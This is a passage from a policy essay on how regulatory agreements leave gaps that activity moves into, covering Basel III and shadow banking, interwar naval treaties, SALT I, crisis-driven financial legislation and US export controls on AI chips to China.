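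This was possible because the nonbank businesses held a lot of equity for their size. The median ratio of equity to assets was 69 percent for nonbank subsidiaries and 10 percent for banks. The typical nonbank subsidiary had only 2 percent of the group's assets but 16 percent of its equity. After 2015, the nonbanks paid much higher dividends to the parent, which invested more in the bank, and the bank kept more of its earnings.

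To show that the rules caused this, the researchers used the historical accident that states opened their borders to out-of-state banks at different times between the 1970s and the 1990s. Holding companies in states that opened early had longer to build complex groups. Banks in those groups gained more capital after 2015, by about 5 percentage points where the state had opened seven years earlier. The equity, assets and lending of the groups as a whole did not change.

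Meanwhile, the nonbank businesses expanded into consumer lending, and their capital ratios, profits and loan quality fell. Viewed alone, the bank looked much safer, but the group had no more capital than before. The same regulator supervised both the bank and the nonbank businesses.

### The long decline of bank lending

Shadow banking was growing long before 2010, so a large part of its later growth would have happened without the new rules. In *The Secular Decline of Bank Balance Sheet Lending* (2024), Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru calculate that banks held 60 percent of American private lending on their own books in 1970 and 35 percent in 2023. At that average pace, the banks' share would have fallen by about six percentage points between 2010 and 2023 with no change in the rules. One major cause of the long decline was that securitization, the bundling of loans for sale to investors,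 became cheaper.

The corporate loan register shows the same thing. Nonbanks held about 20 percent of large corporate term loans in 1993 and 70 percent in 2014, and their share rose fastest between 2002 and 2006. Many of the buyers were collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), vehicles that buy company loans with money raised from bond investors. Basel III came too late to have caused this earlier growth, but some of it may still have been displacement, since banks that were short of capital under the older rules also sold loans.

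Cecchetti and Schoenholtz went further in 2019 and argued that higher requirements had not pushed risk-taking out of the banking system at all. They used data from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Banks' share of financial assets had changed as follows:

| | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 48% | 44% |
| United States | 22% | 25% |
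| Canada | 27% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 54% | 56% |
| Euro area | 60% | just over 40% |

If higher capital requirements drive business away from banks, they argued, banks should have lost the most share where capital rose the most. Instead, American banks gained share even though their capital had risen unusually far, while euro area banks, which had weaker capital ratios, lost a third of theirs.

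The comparison is good evidence against the claim that capital rules explain the worldwide shift, but weaker evidence that the rules moved no activity out of banks. The euro area had its own debt crisis in those years, which hurt its banks for reasons unrelated to the rules. Total assets are also a poor measure of lending. When the Federal Reserve bought bonds after 2008, it paid with newly created deposits at the central bank, which count as bank assets even though no one has borrowed them. American banks' share of all assets could therefore rise while their share of corporate loans fell. Studies that compare banks within a single market avoid both problems, and they consistently find some displacement.

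### What later data show

The latest figures come from the FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025), which covers 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90 percent of the world's output. Nonbanks grew by 9.4 percent in 2024, twice as fast as banks, and held 51 percent of financial assets at the end of the year. The FSB's announcement of the report (2025) put nonbanks' assets at $256.8 trillion.

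These numbers overstate the growth of shadow banking. They include pension funds, insurers and ordinary stock funds, and rising share prices produced over 85 percent of the growth in stock funds in 2024. The nonbank share was also about the same as before the pandemic, so this measure shows no steady shift from banks to nonbanks since then.

The FSB also publishes a narrower total for businesses that carry risks like those of banks, for example because their investors can withdraw money quickly. This total was $76.3 trillion, or 15.4 percent of financial assets, up from 14.5 percent a year earlier. Investment funds held about three-quarters. Finance companies and other lenders that depend on short-term borrowing held $6.1 trillion.

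The narrow total leaves out most private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and similar firms negotiate directly with companies. The FSB excludes most of these lenders because their investors usually can't withdraw at short notice. It also found that countries' official statistics had no standard definition of private credit, so national authorities had to identify the lenders using proxies and market intelligence. Private credit is therefore among the hardest parts of shadow banking to measure, even though it is the part that most resembles displaced bank lending.

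### Did the move make lending riskier?

When a fund rather than a bank holds a loan, the added risk is that the fund may have to stop lending or sell loans when its own investors want their money back. The loan itself is no more likely to default. Irani and colleagues found that in 2008 companies with more nonbank lenders did no worse than others on credit ratings, profits or breaches of their loan terms.

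Among loans outstanding before the 2008 crisis, those with more funding from hedge funds, brokers and other investment funds were more likely to disappear by the end of 2008. An extra 10 percentage points of such funding raised the chance of disappearing by about 4 points, compared with an average chance of 66 percent. Companies generally didn't replace the lost credit with other loans of the same kind. Funding from insurers and pension funds, whose money is committed for years, had no such effect. Loans with more nonbank funding also fell further in price.

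In the leakage formula, the harm ratio depends on who takes over the loan. A pension fund may be a safer holder of a long loan than a bank, whose depositors can withdraw their money in a day. A hedge fund that borrows overnight is probably a riskier holder than a bank. The 2008 evidence concerns lenders that expanded before Basel III, and private credit funds with locked-in investors look more like pension funds than like hedge funds that borrow overnight.

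This advantage weakens when funds promise easier withdrawals to attract individual savers. In February 2026 the asset manager Blue Owl ended regular withdrawals from one of its private credit funds and sold loans to pay investors back. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that rising debt and withdrawals could expose cash shortages in investment funds more generally.

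### How the risk returns to banks

Banks lend heavily to the nonbanks that replaced them, and capital rules encourage this. In the earlier example, a bank that makes the $10 million loan directly needs $1 million of equity under a 10 percent requirement. If a fund makes the loan instead, it might use $3.5 million from its investors and borrow $6.5 million from the bank. The fund's investors take the first losses, so regulators treat the bank's claim as safer. American rules can count a well-protected claim on a pool of loans at 20 percent of its value. The bank would then need only $130,000 of equity, or 2 percent of what it lends, although it still supplies most of the money.

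The bank is better protected, because a pool of such loans would have to lose 35 percent of its value before the bank lost anything. But many banks can hold similar claims on similar funds, and a deep recession could hurt them all at once. Companies and funds also have credit lines at banks that they can draw on in an emergency. Nonbanks have almost never taken over these lines. When American banks sold shares in them between 2002 and 2014, about 92 percent of the buyers were other banks.

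Irani and colleagues cite a study by Kim, Plosser and Santos of what happened after American supervisors issued guidance against risky corporate lending by banks. Nonbanks moved into the business, and they may have borrowed from banks to do so.

These ties between banks and nonbanks loosened between 2007 and 2017. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz report that banks' funding for nonbanks fell from 6.9 to 5.5 percent of bank assets, and nonbanks' claims on banks fell from 8.4 to 6.3 percent of nonbank assets. In the United States, bank lending to nonbanks has since grown quickly, passing $1 trillion in early 2024, according to the Federal Reserve.

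Banks can also transfer risk while keeping the loans. In a synthetic risk transfer, a bank pays outside investors to cover some of the losses on a group of loans, which lowers the capital it needs. The ECB devotes part of its November 2026 review to banks' reliance on these investors. If the investors have borrowed from banks, some of the risk returns to the banking system.

Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 showed how losses pass through these links. Tricolor, a nonbank that sold used cars and lent to buyers with poor credit, financed its loans with bank credit lines. JPMorgan Chase lost about $170 million on Tricolor. First Brands, a maker of car parts, failed owing more than $10 billion, and funds run by the banks Jefferies and UBS were among those exposed. Creditors suspected both companies of pledging the same assets to more than one lender.

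The two failures were only partly private credit losses, though they are often described that way. Banks were among Tricolor's main lenders, and much of First Brands' debt consisted of ordinary syndicated loans. Because fraud is suspected, the failures are also weak evidence about how sound other borrowers are. The losses were small relative to the large banks' capital, and the more lasting concern was that experienced lenders had missed the problem. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FSB still counted private credit among the main risks to the financial system.

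### Is the whole system safer?

Banks can absorb much larger losses than before the crisis. Between 2009 and 2017, the largest banks' capital rose by about 3 percent of their total assets and by more than 7 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The financial system as a whole is safer unless added risk outside banks has cancelled this gain.

Cetorelli and Kundu tested part of that possibility for American holding companies. They assumed that nonbank subsidiaries lost 5 percent of their assets and that parents then restored the subsidiaries' equity to 40 percent of assets. The average parent would use up 18 percent of its spare capital, and 4 percent of parents would run out. The cost of supporting the nonbanks would cancel about 8 percent of the bank's gain in capital at a typical company and 71 percent at the most exposed, which would still keep some of the gain. The 40 percent target is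 four times the equity ratio of the median bank, and a parent that chose a lower target would pay less.

The test covers only nonbanks that belong to banking groups. Independent funds have no parent to rescue them, so governments may feel obliged to step in. In March 2020, when the pandemic caused a rush for cash, the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to support money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time. So nonbanks can benefit from public rescues without meeting the requirements that banks accept in return for protection.

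The financial system is probably safer on balance than it was in 2007. Bank capital has risen by a large and well-measured amount. Leakage would cancel that gain only if the British estimate of it were far too low, or if the new lenders were far more dangerous than banks. Private credit is the most uncertain part, because it has grown large without going through a crisis like that of 2008, and regulators still lack the basic data to estimate how much banks would lose in one.

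## Do gaps come from haste, or from what negotiators chose to leave out?

Gaps in crisis agreements can arise in at least four ways, only one of which involves a shortage of time. Critics often blame haste, and the 1963 test ban and Basel III both followed an emergency and left out an activity that later grew.

Negotiators may have overlooked the channel because they were rushed. If so, it would not appear in the drafts or minutes of the talks, its first use would surprise the parties, and they would probably close it soon afterward, since nobody had meant to leave it open. Or negotiators may have seen the channel and at least one party wanted to keep it. In that case, an early draft might cover it and a party would object, usually one that already had a program or budget for it.

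The parties may also have been willing to give up the activity but unable to check that the others had done so. The records would then show arguments over inspections and counting methods, and the gap would close once detection improved. A government that wants to keep a weapon can easily fake this problem by demanding inspections that it expects the other side to refuse. Finally, the channel may not have existed when the parties signed, in which case nobody would have built or tested anything of the kind before then.

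Two agreements that did not follow a single crisis help separate haste from the other causes. Negotiators finished the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 in twelve weeks and the SALT I agreement on nuclear missiles in two and a half years, but both agreements left large gaps.

### A quick agreement: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. Voters in Britain, France and Italy had also turned against high military spending, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the period. The five countries met in Washington on November 12, 1921, and signed the treaty on February 6, 1922.

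The treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It did not limit the number of cruisers, the next largest gun-armed warships. According to the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), a cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches.

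The negotiators had considered cruisers. On the opening day, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed capping cruisers and destroyers combined at 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 tons for Japan. His plan, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), would also have capped submarines at 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 tons for Japan.

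The cruiser limit failed because of a quarrel over submarines. Britain wanted to abolish them. During the war, it had needed at least 3,000 vessels to hunt German submarines near its coasts, though an average of only nine or ten operated there at a time. The United States then offered to lower its own limit and Britain's to 60,000 tons of submarines each, but France refused to accept less than 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other auxiliary ships. Britain replied that as long as other countries had submarines, it would accept no limit on the ships it used against them. The conference agreed to neither American plan for submarines, as a minister explained in the UK Parliament's *Great powers submarine tonnage*.

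Britain and France thus saw the gap and wanted to keep it. Their decision had little to do with verification, since a cruiser takes years to build in a shipyard and is hard to hide. The American plan, by contrast, left out naval aircraft because navies could easily adapt commercial planes, which made a limit impracticable.

The negotiators do seem to have misjudged how navies would use the gap. The treaty set its ceiling on cruiser size so high partly because Britain already had a few cruisers of nearly 10,000 tons. Navies then treated the ceiling as a standard and built up to it. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that an American naval designer later called the resulting ship "an artificial type" because it gave up armor to fit heavy guns and high speed within the limit.

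By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of these heavy cruisers, and Japan had eight under construction or planned. The United States had authorized eight and started two. By February 1929 it had built, begun or authorized 23. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* notes that France and Japan in particular used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battleship allowances, which is displacement of activity in the strict sense.

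Tonnage figures give a rough leakage rate for two of the navies. Japan gave up six capital ships that it was building or about to start, totaling about 254,000 tons. Its eight heavy cruisers of 1927 came to at most 80,000 tons, so if the treaty caused all of them, the leakage rate was at most 31 percent. The United States gave up 13 unfinished capital ships totaling about 553,000 tons, and its 23 heavy cruisers came to about 230,000 tons, a rate of about 42 percent on the same assumption. These rates probably overstate leakage into cruisers, because both navies would have built some anyway, but they leave out submarines and smaller ships.

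### Eight years to narrow the gap

The three largest naval powers tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in the summer of 1927 and failed. The United States wanted a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain, and planned to use its share for large ships that could cross the Pacific without many bases. Britain had shipping routes all over the world and wanted at least 70 cruisers, mostly smaller ones, totaling about 600,000 tons.

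Talks resumed in 1929 around a "yardstick", a formula for comparing different ships by their size, age and guns. Even American experts disagreed about the values. Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's leading authority on arms limits, rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun because the smaller gun fired faster. He thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value at the end of its life, while the board of senior admirals he had served on said 50 percent. Politicians eventually settled the matter by bargaining over numbers, despite the admirals' objections.

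The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, the British Empire 15 and Japan 12, and it capped lighter cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The final limits, in tons, were close to those the United States had proposed in 1921:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers and destroyers, proposed in 1921 | 450,000 | 450,000 | 270,000 |
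| Cruisers and destroyers, agreed in 1930 | 473,500 | 489,000 | 314,350 |
| Submarines, proposed in 1921 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 54,000 |
| Submarines, agreed in 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Negotiators at the Washington conference therefore had a workable limit available from the first day. More drafting time would have helped only if it had changed what Britain and France wanted.

One smaller gap does look like an oversight. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward a country's limit. Japan began building one in 1929. Within months, the London treaty closed the gap by extending the definition to carriers of any size (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). We would expect a gap to close this quickly when no party, or only one, has a strong interest in keeping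 it.

The London treaty left new gaps. France and Italy did not accept its tonnage limits on cruisers and destroyers. The treaty also exempted warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan put so many weapons on torpedo boats of about that size that one capsized in 1934. Japan also built large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest the category allowed, and later replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

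### A slow agreement: SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. They followed years of missile building on both sides, and no single crisis prompted them. In May 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles.

The interim agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles. The United States kept 1,054 silos for long-range missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement also capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

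That omission mattered because of a new technology, MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which lets one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. The United States first flight-tested it in August 1968, more than a year before the talks began, and deployed its first MIRVed missiles in June 1970, during the talks. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV when it signed.

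The American program shows what the freeze allowed. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles in submarines:

(550 × 3) + (496 × 10) = 6,610 warheads on 1,046 launchers

With one warhead each, the same launchers would have carried 1,046. The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s. By the mid-1980s, 818 of its silos held missiles that could carry about 5,800 warheads. The totals for both arsenals, including bombs carried by aircraft, were roughly:

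| | 1972 | 1979 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 9,200 | 61% |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 5,000 | 100% |

Little of this growth was clearly displacement. The United States had planned its MIRVed missiles before the talks, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses, and had deployed many of them by 1972. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have copied them even without a freeze. But once the number of launchers was fixed, adding warheads became the main way to expand a missile force, so the agreement probably strengthened an existing trend. The treaty on missile defenses removed much of the original reason for MIRV, but both countries kept deploying it.

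### What the negotiators knew about MIRV

American and Soviet negotiators discussed a MIRV ban. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment of such weapons. That same month the American delegation proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet delegation proposed to ban their production and deployment but not their testing, and its proposal included no inspections.

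Each offer favored the country that made it. The American offer would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a technology that the United States had already tested, while the Soviet offer would have stopped American production and let Soviet engineers catch up. Neither side worked hard to combine the offers, and American military leaders opposed giving up their advantage.

Verification was difficult because a satellite cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. But each side could follow the other's flight tests with radar and ships, and neither could have relied on MIRVs it had not tested. A test ban might therefore have worked if the two countries had agreed to it before the United States finished its tests. SALT II, signed in June 1979, largely solved the counting problem with a rule that if a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that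 type counted as having them. The negotiators could have written such a rule in 1972, so verification cannot be the whole explanation.

Henry Kissinger, who ran the American side of the talks as national security adviser, said in 1974 that he regretted not having thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like. He had two and a half years to think about it, so his regret is weak evidence that haste caused the gap. Like the delegates in Washington in 1922, Kissinger knew about the gap but underestimated its consequences.

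SALT II limited the number of missiles that could carry multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The US Senate never ratified it, but the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept to it until 1986. START I, signed in 1991, was the first treaty to cap the warheads themselves.

### Comparing four agreements

The same questions can be asked of the test ban and Basel III:

| Agreement | Time spent negotiating | Was the gap known at signature? | Why it was left | Years until it was narrowed |
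|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 12 weeks | Yes; the United States had proposed a limit | Britain and France wanted to keep the ships | 8 |
| Test ban (1963) | 10 days, after nearly 5 years of earlier talks | Yes; the exemption was in a 1962 draft | No agreement on inspections; the US military also wanted the tests | 11 to a signed limit, 27 until it took effect |
| SALT I (1972) | 2.5 years | Yes; the United States was already deploying MIRVs | Both countries wanted the weapons; warheads were also hard to count | 7 to an unratified limit, 19 to a cap on warheads |
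| Basel III (2010) | About 2 years | Yes; governments were already discussing shadow banks | The negotiators supervised only banks | About 4 for American money market funds; private credit still largely open after 16 |

Negotiators did not miss the main gap for lack of time in any of the four cases. The slowest talks, on SALT I, left a gap at least as serious as the quickest talks did. Basel III does not fully fit any of the four explanations. In November 2010, a month before the Basel Committee published the full rules, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies asked the FSB for proposals on shadow banking, so the gap was already known. But the Committee's members could not write rules for firms they did not supervise. Private credit was also much smaller then, so its later growth was partly a new development.

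The table also suggests that haste and gaps may go together because leaving out the hardest issue makes an agreement quicker to reach, which critics tend to miss. The test ban took ten days in Moscow largely because Khrushchev and Kennedy had stopped insisting on their terms for underground tests. If negotiators had kept cruisers in the Washington treaty, the conference would have lasted much longer or failed, as the Geneva conference did five years later.

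These four cases show that a serious gap can arise without haste, but they are too few to show how often haste causes one. If oversight caused half of all the gaps in agreements like these, a random sample of four would still contain no gap caused by oversight one time in sixteen. If it caused 30 percent, that would happen about one time in four. These four are also not a random sample. They are famous because their gaps had large consequences, and a gap that nobody wanted may close so quickly that few people remember it, as the one for small aircraft carriers did. Three of the four are arms agreements between rivals with experienced staffs, and only two followed a crisis.

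### The case that crises produce bad rules

In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), the Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued that American financial laws suffer from being written in crises. Voters and the press demand action, so legislators who want to be reelected must respond before anyone understands what went wrong. They turn to existing proposals that advocates had designed for other problems. The resulting laws are very hard to change.

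One of Romano's main examples is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of corporate accounting scandals. It required companies to have independent audit committees and restricted what other services their auditors could sell them. Advocates had promoted such measures for years, although there was little research evidence that they would prevent audit failures. Congress then took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from an outside check on their internal controls, one of the law's most disputed requirements.

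The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, ran to 848 pages, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933. It left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write 400 rules and missed 104 deadlines in the first year. Romano doubts that Congress delegated so much in order to gain time for better information. Romano thinks legislators more likely wanted to be able to take credit if the rules worked and blame the agencies if they failed.

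Romano's argument is less about haste than it first appears. Romano considers the Basel rules, which central bankers and regulators have negotiated among themselves since the 1980s, no more successful than the work of Congress. An earlier version, Basel II, let banks use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they needed, and those ratings failed badly in 2008. Extra time would not remove the deeper cause Romano gives, which is that finance changes faster than anyone can write rules for it, so rules tend to address the last problem.

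A later test gives partial support. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, compared 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten came during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. These ten averaged 1,220 restrictive words, such as "shall" and "prohibited", compared with 339 in the other fifteen. They also averaged 612 words that signal conditions and exceptions, such as "unless", compared with 218 in the others.

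Crisis laws therefore contained more restrictions and were more complicated, but Romano says that more regulation, or more complex regulation, is not necessarily a mistake. The study also did not count gaps. A law with many restrictions may leave fewer activities uncovered, or its exceptions may create new gaps, and word counts cannot show which happened.

### The reply that a crisis may be the only chance

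Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that reform tends to follow crashes but draws the opposite conclusion. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little reason to pay for lobbying. The financial industry is organized and rich, so it usually gets its way in normal times. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organize the investors, and for a while reform can pass. A reformer who waits for better information may miss the chance.

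Coffee argues that laws to protect against the failure of the whole financial system are especially hard to pass in normal times because they have no natural supporters. Pension funds and unions, which usually speak for investors, may side with the industry, since tighter rules can reduce lending and employment. Coffee concedes that crisis laws contain flaws but says the flaws are usually corrected quickly. The larger danger is that regulators write weak rules and enforce them halfheartedly, and that the law itself is eventually cut back. By 2012 regulators had already relaxed Dodd-Frank's rules on executive pay.

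Romano and Coffee disagree about what happens after a crisis law passes. Coffee describes a cycle of reform and erosion. Romano (2024) found that the volume of American banking rules rose over the century to 2015 with only a few short dips, which does not look like that cycle. But officials can stop enforcing a rule that is still law, and a word count would not show this.

Other scholars doubt that major laws depend on crises as much as either of them thinks. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) ranked laws by importance using citations and found that the link with crises was strong for securities laws but much weaker for banking laws, so reformers who wait for the next banking crisis may be wasting time. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examined seven major American financial laws passed between 1913 and 2020 and found that a close election or a giant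 bank merger could also set off reform. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent. Romano argues that the first study's list of laws is unsuitable for testing the claim about crises.

For international agreements, the history of the test ban supports Coffee's side. The missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to sign a partial treaty, and a full ban was probably not achievable. The Washington treaty shows that a partial deal can also pass without a crisis if voters are tired enough of paying for an arms race.

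Romano's proposed remedy is for legislators to act during the crisis but include a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless they review and renew it. Romano and Levin (2021) defend the idea in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, arguing that crisis laws are hard to change while new financial products keep appearing.

The arms agreements fit this idea fairly well. The Washington treaty called for another conference within about a decade, and SALT I was due to expire after five years. The parties signed new limits covering the main gaps in these agreements after eight and seven years, respectively. The test ban had no end date, and its parties took eleven years even to sign limits that narrowed its gap. The differences are small, and a fixed term also allows a party that dislikes the limits to let them lapse. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty,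 and at the end of 1936 the limits on battleships expired along with those on cruisers.

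## What have controls on AI chips already shown?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides the longest record of AI activity moving around limits. The restrictions cover the sale of certain hardware, and over the next four years Chinese AI companies turned to redesigned chips, foreign subsidiaries, rented data centers and the outputs of American models.

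One important weakness in the comparison with crisis agreements is that the United States imposed the chip controls on China instead of negotiating them with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first rule, describes the main control as "unilateral". Each party to a treaty gains from the other side's restraint, but China gains nothing from complying with the chip controls, so people probably get around them more than they would an agreed limit. The controls also make gaps look easier to close than they would be under a treaty, because the bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, can amend its rules without asking China. Limits on underground nuclear tests took 27 years to come into force after 1963, partly because both superpowers had to consent.

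### Chips designed around the limits

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that work in parallel and constantly exchange results. The rule of October 7, 2022 therefore set two tests, and a chip needed a license for China only if it met both. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on a performance score:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

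A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Officials presumed they would deny most applications, so the license requirement came close to a ban.

Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sold a training chip called the A100 that scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 instead, and then the H800, a version of its newer H100. Both kept the arithmetic speed that matters for AI, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes per second or less, according to *Where the Chips Fall* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Links that slow exempted a chip from the rule, however fast it calculated.

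The bureau issued a revised rule on October 17, 2023, which took effect a month later. The rule dropped the link test because the bureau had concluded that chips like the A800 offered "nearly comparable" training capability, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A data center chip now needed a full license if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density (its score divided by its area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The density test caught modern chips that were individually modest but could do the same work in larger numbers. Some weaker chips went through a lighter procedure.

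Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 that would have triggered the lighter procedure for a chip of its density. It needed no license until April 2025, 17 months after the revised rule took effect. In July 2025 the government reversed itself and said it would license H20 sales.

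Nvidia's specifications show that each Chinese version gave up mainly what the rule of the day measured:

| Chinese version | Compared with | Arithmetic speed for AI | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | the same | a third slower |
| H800 | H100 | about the same | less than half |
| H20 | H100 | 15% | the same |

In January 2026 the government loosened the restriction itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to American users, and require buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The policy made it possible to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic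 speed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that these sales will help China develop better frontier models.

Chinese companies also made more advanced chips of their own. The 2022 controls on manufacturing equipment aimed to hold Chinese factories at 14 to 16 nanometers, a label for how finely a factory can make a chip's features. In September 2023 a Huawei phone appeared with a 7-nanometer processor. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made it by passing the chip through older machines several times. In 2024 the United States restricted the fast memory used in AI processors, because Huawei's best AI processors still relied on memory from Samsung.

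### Subsidiaries, affiliates and smugglers

The first chip rule depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could buy restricted chips through a subsidiary in another country. The 2023 revision extended the controls to 43 more countries. It also applied them to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. CSET notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had never before based a control on a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

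Exporters later could not be sure whether that fix and other older requirements still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The bureau did not confirm until May 31, 2026 that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

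A separate set of restrictions applies to companies on the Entity List, a government blacklist. A listed company could buy through an unlisted affiliate. CSIS describes several chipmakers linked to Huawei that operated this way until the bureau listed them in 2024, in a batch of 140 companies. In another case, SMIC connected an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers. The two buildings worked as a single factory, although the controls treated them differently.

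On September 29, 2025, the bureau tried to cover affiliates as a class by extending the restrictions to any company, in any country, that was at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) explains. Six weeks later, the United States suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026, and in return China suspended new controls on rare earth exports, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one-year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion*. American officials knowingly reopened the gap for affiliates because they valued access to the minerals more.

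The affiliates gap mattered less for AI chips than for factory equipment and other goods, because exporters already needed a license to sell the most advanced chips to any Chinese buyer.

Smuggling violates the controls and so does not count as displacement, but it still affects the leakage rate, because smuggled chips make the fall in the covered channel smaller than the fall in legal sales. CSIS cites investigations that found bulk orders of more than $100 million, some for complete servers.

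### Renting chips abroad

A developer in China can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. For nearly twenty years, the American government had not counted sales of cloud computing power as exports, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, which was blacklisted, rented time on A100 chips through third parties.

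CSET pointed out this gap as soon as the 2023 revision appeared, and expected the government to address it within about a year. But the House of Representatives did not pass a bill to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access until January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, and the bill still needed Senate approval. By then the Institute for Security and Technology considered remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips.

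The bureau eventually issued a rule, dated November 19, 2026, that controls the chips rather than the rental service, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement also applies if a data center that already has the chips later starts using them that way. Computing power is "significant" if the chips involved have a combined performance score above 12 million.

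An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025. At 40 percent of their top speed, a typical rate in training, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform that many. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training such a model at one rented site.

Under the rule, data centers that share work over a network count as one site, while unconnected ones count separately. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many separate operators. This would work better for running finished models and small experiments than for a single large training run, in which all the chips must constantly exchange results.

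The same regulation added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the bureau saw a risk of diversion to China. Data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

### Distillation

Chip rules cover hardware, so they do not stop a developer from training its model on a stronger model's answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers could reuse the answer to one expensive query to an American model this way. In 2024, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples to improve one of Alibaba's models.

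American security agencies gave distillation much more weight in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper.

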